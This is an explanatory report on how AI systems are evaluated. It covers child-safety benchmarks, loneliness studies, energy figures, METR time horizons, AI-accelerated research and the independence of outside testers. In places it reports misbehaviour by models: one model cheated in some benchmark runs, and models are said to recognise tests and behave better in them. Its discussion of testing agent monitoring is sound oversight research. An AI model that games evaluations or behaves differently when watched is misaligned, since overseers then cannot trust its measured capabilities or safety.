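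These models can therefore answer a child suitably, but often don't unless the prompt shows that a child is asking. Some of the low scores are unavoidable, since an adult who asks how babies are made should get an adult answer. But a product that children use needs some way to recognise them, and a ten-year-old can enter a false date of birth. A high score on prompts that state the child's age doesn't show that an app will answer suitably when it doesn't know the age.

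In replies about self-harm and mental health, the model refused without giving adequate guidance 83.8 percent of the time. A scoring rule that counts every refusal as safe would have passed those replies, but a refusal that doesn't suggest where to get help could be dangerous for a child who is thinking about self-harm.

Telling a child to talk to a parent can also be bad advice. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be the one causing harm. About a quarter sent the child to a parent or relative anyway, and only 31 percent clearly recommended an adult outside the situation.

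The commercial models in the test were small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the scores may not apply to the leading models. Apps may also have protections, such as parental controls, that a test of the model alone leaves out.

### Harms that build up over months

KIDBench also includes 100 simulated conversations in which another language model plays a child who keeps asking innocent follow-up questions. Reply quality dropped by as much as 0.96 points, so a model that answers the first question well may handle a later one badly.

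Children can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot even if every reply is good. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about an argument with her best friend. The chatbot is kind, agrees that the friend was unfair and says she can come back any time. A grader would probably give this reply a high mark. Over the next four months, she sends the chatbot 20 messages a day, about 2,400 in all, and stops calling the friend. A grader could read all 2,400 replies and give each one a high mark, because the harm is that she no longer calls her friend, and grading the replies doesn't measure that.

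Longer simulations could show whether a model tries to keep users talking when they want to leave, claims to miss them, or ever suggests that they speak to a person. Arif and colleagues mention two tests that come closer to this than KIDBench does. CAREBench covers emotional dependency, along with grooming and manipulation, and KORA simulates conversations with children of several ages. But a simulated child has no friends to lose, so researchers would have to follow real children for months to learn whether the behavior these tests detect hurts anyone.

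### Does AI make young people lonelier?

In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. The researchers warn that they can't tell from this whether AI made people lonelier, lonely people turned to AI, or something else explains both.

The second explanation could produce a strong link by itself. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and half of the lonely ones try an AI companion, compared with a quarter of the rest.

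| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI companion | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Don't use one | 100 | 600 | 14% |

The users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though AI hasn't changed how anyone feels. Hopelab cites evidence that people who can't get mental health care are especially likely to talk to AI about their problems, which fits this pattern.

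Surveys can also link AI use to less isolation. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes a study in which teenagers who didn't use AI were the most isolated, while the largest group, who used it often but within limits, had the strongest social lives. But the non-users were also the poorest group, and poverty could have caused both their isolation and their lack of access to AI, so the study doesn't show that AI reduces loneliness.

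A randomised experiment can separate these explanations. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot.

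The effect is small, and the study found no significant change in people's emotional state or general well-being. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, which may have influenced how they described their feelings. The difference in loneliness was larger two weeks after the experiment (0.16), but by then only 76 percent of the two-week group and 66 percent of the one-day group were still responding. If lonelier people dropped out at different rates in the two groups, the 0.16 figure could be misleading.

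The experiment also doesn't settle the question about teenagers and AI companions, because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Giving up a tool for writing emails is different from giving up something you regard as a friend. A similar trial could ask teenagers who already have AI companions to take a break, with their parents' consent. That would be easier to justify than giving companions to children who don't have them, although researchers would need to be careful with anyone who relied on the chatbot for support.

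### What does a figure for energy or water per query leave out?

Developers rarely give energy figures when they release a model. In the study by Reuel and colleagues, Meta's release reports averaged 2.75 out of 3 for environmental detail, OpenAI's 0.29 and Anthropic's 0. Environmental information sometimes comes out later, as it did for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's Mistral Large about six to 18 months after release, when many customers had already chosen a model.

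A company may also publish figures for a typical query. It might report, for example, that the median query uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity and 0.3 millilitres of water. These amounts are probably negligible for one person asking a few questions a day.

But the median can hide the heaviest uses. If 99 out of 100 queries use 0.3 watt-hours and the last one sets off a long agent task that uses 300, the median is still 0.3. The average is 3.3, 11 times as high, and the electricity bill depends on the average.

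The figure may also leave out the energy used to train the model, the water that power stations use to generate the electricity, and the impact of making the chips. Researchers don't agree on what to count in an AI system's footprint, according to Reuel and colleagues, and supply chain effects remain largely unmeasured. Two companies' figures can be compared only if both explain what they included. The study therefore gave its top score only to reports that showed how the developer calculated the number.

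Calculating total use also requires knowing the number of queries. At a billion queries a day, the announced per-query figures come to 300 megawatt-hours of electricity and 300,000 litres of water. If the company halves the energy per query but the number of queries triples, its total energy use still rises by half.

People who live near a planned data centre have questions about that one site, and none of this would answer them. They may want to know how much power the site will draw on the hottest afternoon of the year, where its water will come from, and who will pay for new power lines. A company's average covers all its sites and all seasons. If the 300,000 litres come from 30 sites, each uses 10,000 a day on average, but one site in a dry region might use 100,000, mostly in summer. And if the centre is for training models, it may not handle any queries.

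Even the developer sometimes lacks local information about the data centres it uses. One person interviewed for the study said some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal their data centres' zip codes. Residents would do better to ask the data centre's operator and the local water and electricity companies for figures, and planning authorities could require those figures before giving permission.

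### Whose harms do benchmarks measure?

*The Benchmark Trap* argues that the people who make benchmarks help decide whose problems developers work on, because they choose the questions and the right answers, and developers improve what the benchmark measures. The paper cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, which found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. Data about other regions costs money to collect and wouldn't raise a model's score on such a benchmark, so a developer has little reason to pay for it. The model then works less well for people in those regions, and its score doesn't show this.

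The paper calls the injustice "avoidable" because rich companies and institutions have the power to change which tests count. It doesn't claim that anyone planned the injustice. Most benchmark makers mean well, and each choice can be reasonable on its own.

When Arif and colleagues translated the questions in KIDBench, replies in Urdu scored significantly lower than those in English, Mandarin or Hindi, with especially large drops for some of the smaller models. A developer that tested only in English would have missed this. Outside evaluators miss things too, since most of them study popular American and Chinese models.

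One reply is that wider coverage needs agreed standards, and people disagree about the values behind them. Reuel and colleagues call bias and social impact "contested domains". Parents in Lahore and Stockholm may want a chatbot to tell a nine-year-old different things about sex, and a benchmark can't score the answer without favoring one view. If every community wrote its own test, nobody could compare the results, and a company could advertise only its best score.

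*The Benchmark Trap* accepts that science needs some shared standards, but argues that they should come from debate among people with conflicting views. It also argues that regulators should rely on repeated local tests for particular uses instead of one general score. Local testing seems right for a school system choosing an AI tutor, but it is less practical for a small developer with users in 100 countries.

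KIDBench applies the same protections against harm and exploitation everywhere, but uses separate rules for each country on matters such as family roles and where a child should seek help. Every model got its highest cultural score for Nigeria, and most got their lowest for Pakistan or India. It's hard to tell whether the models adapt better to Nigeria or whether the rules for Nigeria are easier to satisfy. The rules might also differ from those that parents in each country would have written.

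Separate scores for the two parts would make disagreements easier to handle. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help an adult groom a child, so a single international standard could cover that. A ministry that disagreed with the rules on family roles could then replace them with its own and still use the results on grooming.

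## How fast is AI improving, and what will it do next?

AI is improving very quickly at software tasks that a program can check. The length of the tasks that the best models can complete has been doubling about every four months. We know much less about how fast models are improving at work that needs judgement. Some evidence also suggests that AI now speeds up AI research, which would make past trends a poor guide to 2027.

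### Why benchmarks stop being informative

A benchmark can't show much progress once models get nearly everything right. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly on a test of 200 equally hard questions, and each of the next three models has ten times its predecessor's odds of answering a question correctly. The scores will be about 100, 182, 198 and 200. The three improvements in odds are equally large, but they add 82 correct answers, then 16, then 2. A couple of mistakes in the answer key would hide the last improvement.

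Models can reach the top of a benchmark's scale within a year or two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results where models' scores rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

Testers can write a harder test, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this by putting many tests on a single scale, so testers can add harder ones as models master the easier ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. But a point on the index has no everyday meaning. METR instead measures progress in hours of human work, which people can picture more easily but are also more likely to misread.

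### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
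3. It gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task, then checks the runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The newsletter Understanding AI gives an example of a long task, which takes people about eight hours. They have to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, without breaking any of the tool's functions.

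A simple version of the curve looks like this, where t is the length of the task and h is the 50 percent horizon:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

A hypothetical model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed at 80 percent of two-hour tasks, 50 percent of eight-hour tasks and 33 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would therefore be two hours. An employer who needed 99 percent success could rely on it only for tasks of about five minutes, if the same curve held for tasks that short. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Real models' curves can be steeper or flatter.

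### The latest figures and how uncertain they are

GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. These figures come from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In the rest of the title, METR warns that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

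METR's earlier results show why.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No reliable figure | – |

The first two rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January. The Opus 4.6 figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally because the model had nearly reached the limit of what the test can measure.

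There are too few long tasks. Only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR calls any estimate above 16 hours on this set unreliable. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help, but timing people on them is expensive.

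GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem because it cheated in some runs. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust.

The doubling time also depends on the period. In January, METR put it at 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Horizon estimates depend on the choice of tasks too. Changing the task set raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 percent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent.

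Outside checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower all the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the trend would look much the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

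Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to be wary of claims such as Understanding AI's that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, since that figure measures how much longer the tasks took people.

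### What a week-long horizon doesn't mean

METR's time horizons describe how long tasks take a person, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often take a time horizon to mean instead that a model can do any job of that length, or that it can work alone for that long. Faisal's headline says that AI can finish "a week's worth of human work", though the article also mentions that models still fail on judgement. Anthropic's essay on how AI is speeding up AI development states that METR found Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours.

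METR lists several reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. The tasks are mostly about software. METR found similar growth in other fields, but expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The human times also measure how long a task takes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code might finish an eight-hour task in a morning. And most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

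A model with a 50 percent success rate may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon as METR first measured it, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were which would find the model much more useful than the average suggests.

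Evidence from inside companies suggests that horizons are much shorter in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based horizons at 80 percent success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam used horizons inferred from models' index scores. Some of the gap is also expected because company staff know their projects well and would finish the same task sooner than METR's newcomers. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a similar experience. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index, on its own real tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

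### What happens if the trend continues?

Anyone can extrapolate a time horizon with one line of arithmetic:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months)

Eight hours grows to 64 hours in a year if it doubles every four months, and to about 26 hours if it doubles every seven months.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 81 hours | 813 hours |
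| 4 months | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| 7 months | 26 hours | 86 hours |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, after two years it would reach about three months of full-time work, compared with about two weeks if it doubles every seven months. METR has published data that support either doubling time, depending on the starting year.

The starting point is uncertain as well. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is more than 14 months of progress, so two people who agreed on the trend could still disagree by over a year about when a model will reach a given horizon.

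Past forecasts have missed in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead predicted faster progress than occurred. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI taking over AI research by 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. They later revised that estimate to about 75 percent.

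Even a perfect extrapolation of time horizons wouldn't show when AI could replace programmers, because nobody knows how long a horizon would have to be for a company to do without them, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They turned to other evidence, chiefly how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

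### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI makes AI research faster, each new model can help build the next one sooner. In the extreme case, which people call recursive self-improvement, AI would do the research itself.

Companies mostly measure activity. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that OpenAI's researchers use coding agents all day, write code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), adds measures such as how researchers divide their time and what the agents cost compared with human labour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three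 measures that every company could publish: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

These figures show how much researchers use AI, but they can rise much faster than progress does. OpenAI warns of this because research has many possible bottlenecks. Software firms have likewise produced far more code but only somewhat more releases.

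METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the overall pace. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that capabilities at the company have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

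The speed-up is fairly well supported, but readers can't check the claim about AI's role in it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A faster rise in an index isn't enough to establish AI's role. Epoch AI's index sped up by a similar amount in April 2024, when AI was doing far less of the research, and Epoch AI links that change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier.

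Researchers also disagree about how much faster people would have to work to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in labour:

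speed-up in labour = (speed-up in methods)²

Using a slightly wider range of two to three for methods, Cotra gets a labour speed-up of four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as research advances, so the current figure may be closer to ten. That is near the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. But in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that a fivefold labour speed-up would be enough to double progress, while Anthropic thought it would take about 40-fold, around ten times the gain it was seeing. Because these estimates differ so much, we can infer little about the pace of AI from a survey of how productive researchers feel.

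### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

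METR had access to the company, so its estimate is much better evidence for this purpose than a benchmark score. But the forecast moved by more than a year largely because of one report about one company, and the report's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

There are also reasons to take the estimate seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds it consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Public models alone could suggest steady progress with one jump, at Claude Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

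After METR's report, Davidson finds it considerably more likely that AI will soon automate AI research. His view has changed less on whether progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, because faster researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. The pace has doubled without a shortage of computing power preventing it, but a shortage could still slow researchers later.

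### Could people and organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

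Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. If discovery takes three years and trials take seven, making discovery ten times as fast shortens the whole process from ten years to 7.3. They treat this as a reason to ask how to make trials faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations, rather than as proof that AI will change little.

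This is compatible with METR's findings, because a company's models could improve twice as fast while hospitals adopt them at the usual speed. The real disagreement is about AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. METR's November update also included work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

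If research depends heavily on choosing good questions, this weakness could hold back automation even as time horizons keep growing. But progress at Anthropic seems to have doubled while people still chose many of the questions, so AI can evidently speed up research a good deal without this skill. Repeating these open-ended tests on each new model would be a sensible way to find out whether AI could also replace the researchers.

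### What would a legal limit on the pace need?

A law that limited how fast AI may improve would have to define improvement. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training (lower is better). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

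Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
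| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Companies could also change the number by training or testing a model differently. A limit might lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so a regulator could compare how fast two companies' figures fall but not the figures themselves.

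Different measures can also give conflicting results on whether progress has sped up at all. OpenAI's loss data recently broke from their trend, while two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until researchers understand such gaps, a company could exceed a limit by one measure while staying well within it by another.

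The measure must also be precise enough for the period it covers. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points on its index, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so that interval is as wide as about six months of progress. Over three months, the best score would rise by 3.5 points at the normal pace and 7 points at double that pace, and error in the scores could easily hide the difference. Over a year, the difference would be 14 points and much easier to see, but the company would already have had a year of the progress that the law was meant to prevent.

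A limit such as "twice the normal pace" also needs a baseline. METR compared the past year with a period that began around March 2024. If a law used the two years before that as its baseline, the increase would also include the 90 percent acceleration that Epoch AI reported, and today's pace might be more than three times normal instead of about twice. Legislators would have to write the baseline into the law, or companies would argue for whichever one suited them.

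The rule would have to cover unreleased models, because Anthropic's unreleased models changed the estimate. If the rule applied only to acceleration caused by AI, someone would also have to separate AI's contribution from those of extra computing power and human ideas. So far, METR has only guessed at those shares.

Even a good measure of how fast AI is improving can't show how fast is too fast. Pachocki's proposal avoids choosing a speed by tying each limit to how well a company can understand and monitor its models. Regulators would then also have to measure how well companies can do this, which is probably harder than measuring capability.

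## Who ran the tests, can the public see the results, and did anyone act on them?

Developers run most of the evaluations they cite when they release a model. Outsiders run some too, but often with limited access, and the developer may review their report before the public sees it. The US government now has its own tests of models' hacking ability and keeps their rules secret. Outside testers have reported many serious risks, but companies have publicly tied a specific fix to only about one in seven.

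### How METR's test of GPT-5 reached the public

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 to 7 August 2025 and labels it a "Partnership" with the developer. The evaluation's best-known result was a time horizon of a little over two hours, a figure from before METR changed its set of tasks.

Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's terms for outside testers. They got early versions of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the final release candidates. But they worked under non-disclosure agreements, so they needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and OpenAI could redact their reports. METR did publish its full report.

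The review is meant to protect confidential information, which is reasonable if a report describes, for example, a way to bypass a safety filter. But a company could also use the review to cut an embarrassing result, and someone who reads only the final version can't tell whether that happened.

Testers can avoid the review by waiting until a model is public and then testing it on their own, but by then the results come too late to affect the developer's decision to release it. Independent testing is easiest with open-weight models. For example, METR's evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen is labeled "No company involvement".

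OpenAI didn't have to act on METR's result. The disclosure laws described earlier mostly require developers to assess and report risks, rather than fix problems that outsiders find.

### Who pays the testers?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and their funders. Developers ran 68 percent of them internally, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or just over two per system card. The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and in some cases developers fund the organisations that help evaluate their models. The rest of the known money comes mainly from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be other payments.

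*FLARE-AI* (2026) calls a contractor hired by the developer a "second-party" evaluator and reserves "third-party" for independent testers. The distinction matters to anyone who reads that a model has had "external testing", because even a very competent contractor has an incentive to please the developer.

Testers can depend on companies for access as well as money, because companies hold the data, logs and models that testers need. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), this lets companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does it and what becomes public. A non-profit that takes no fees might still worry that it will lose early access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report.

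*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay from the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations claim to be independent of AI companies but aren't, and that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from the companies. The worry about the burden of proof is fair in a system where a model goes on sale unless a tester finds something wrong. But without outside tests, the public would have to rely on developers' own results, which wouldn't put a heavier burden on the developers.

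Evaluators also have ties to people who campaign for AI regulation. *The AI Eval Political Economy* predicts that opponents of regulation will point out that some groups calling for mandatory tests have links to organisations that would earn money from the testing. Leicht, who wrote the paper, suggests that evaluators become ordinary for-profit firms and leave the policy arguments to others. That might reduce the suspicion of political bias, but it would make the firms more dependent on fees from developers. This would probably work better if a government or an industry-wide fund paid the evaluators, so that a developer couldn't punish a bad result by hiring someone else.

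### Why isn't access enough?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside testers often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word, so a developer and a tester can disagree about what the code requires and both claim to be following it.

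At minimum, a tester can send prompts and read the answers, which is called black-box access. With white-box access, the tester can also examine the model's internal workings or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside testers increasingly need white-box access because models can recognise tests and behave better in them.

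Even white-box access to a model shows little about the company that runs it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in its offices. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. The paper's main example of why this is necessary is the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing, a stage that a pre-release check of the finished product would not cover.

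Access of this kind is becoming more common. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, although people still question the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. The companies still have considerable discretion. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes its member companies' practices and supports outside assessments "where appropriate".

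Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the next problem of how to get useful results once evaluators have access. Suppose an evaluator can open the records of ten million agent runs but has time to read only 1,000, chosen at random. If the agents misbehave once in 100,000 runs, the records contain about 100 incidents, yet the evaluator has only a 1 percent chance of seeing even one. If the evaluator sees none, the company could truthfully announce that an independent evaluator with full access had found no misbehaviour.

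The evaluator could learn more by choosing a question first. To find out whether the company would notice an agent that broke its rules, she could stage 50 violations and count how many the monitoring system catches. This requires much less access than reviewing ten million records, but she would need permission to interfere with a working system. She would also need to agree with the company beforehand on what counts as a bad result, because otherwise it could call 40 catches out of 50 a good start or a success.

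It also matters who produced the facts. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* separates generating evidence from analysing it, two tasks that take very different skills. For example, a specialist might try to break into a company's computers, while someone else judges what the result means for overall risk. According to the essay, companies will probably supply most of the facts for a risk assessment. Anthropic supplied most of the facts for METR's October report on AI research at the company.

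According to the essay, such an assessor could help by "laundering private evidence into sharable conclusions". The public can't see the evidence but can read a trusted outsider's conclusions about it. This could be very useful, but readers must trust the assessor's judgement, and for that they need to know who the assessor is and what the company let the assessor see.

### What would an audit card tell the reader?

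*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report this context. An audit card can be a separate document or a section of a system card. It explains the testers' choices and states their assumptions and the test's limits. It also covers six specific subjects.

To see how much of this evaluators already report, the team read 20 reports on leading AI systems from October 2023 to February 2025. Some came from developers and some from outsiders. The team gave a report 2 for a thorough account of a subject, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none.

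| What the card should cover | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What they tested, and for what purpose | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Their access to the model, time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
| How the developer or funder chose and paid them | 0.15 |
| Who reviewed the work, and how to report mistakes | 1.10 |

The reports scored lowest on access and independence, which a sceptical reader would probably ask about first. Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access, and none gave a thorough account. Seventeen did not include any information about how the testers were selected or paid. The three exceptions were developers' own papers, one from Cohere and two from Google. All seven reports by outside testers, including those by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, scored zero on this.

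These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. A report could get full marks for review by saying that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. Practices may also have improved since early 2025. For instance, METR's "Partnership" labels now show whether the developer was involved, though not how much the developer could change.

A useful card could be short. An invented example might read: "We had the final model for ten working days, with its filters on. The developer paid us and removed two paragraphs from our report. We tested only in English." A reader who saw this beside a headline like "independent experts find no serious risk" would know how much to trust the headline.

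The card wouldn't make those testers more independent, and someone would have to check its accuracy. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Audit cards could contribute to that if a company treated a completed card as proof of safety. Staufer and colleagues allow redactions, which seem acceptable as long as the card shows where they are.

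### The US government's secret framework

The US government has become a tester itself. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, calls for a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and defence, administers the benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

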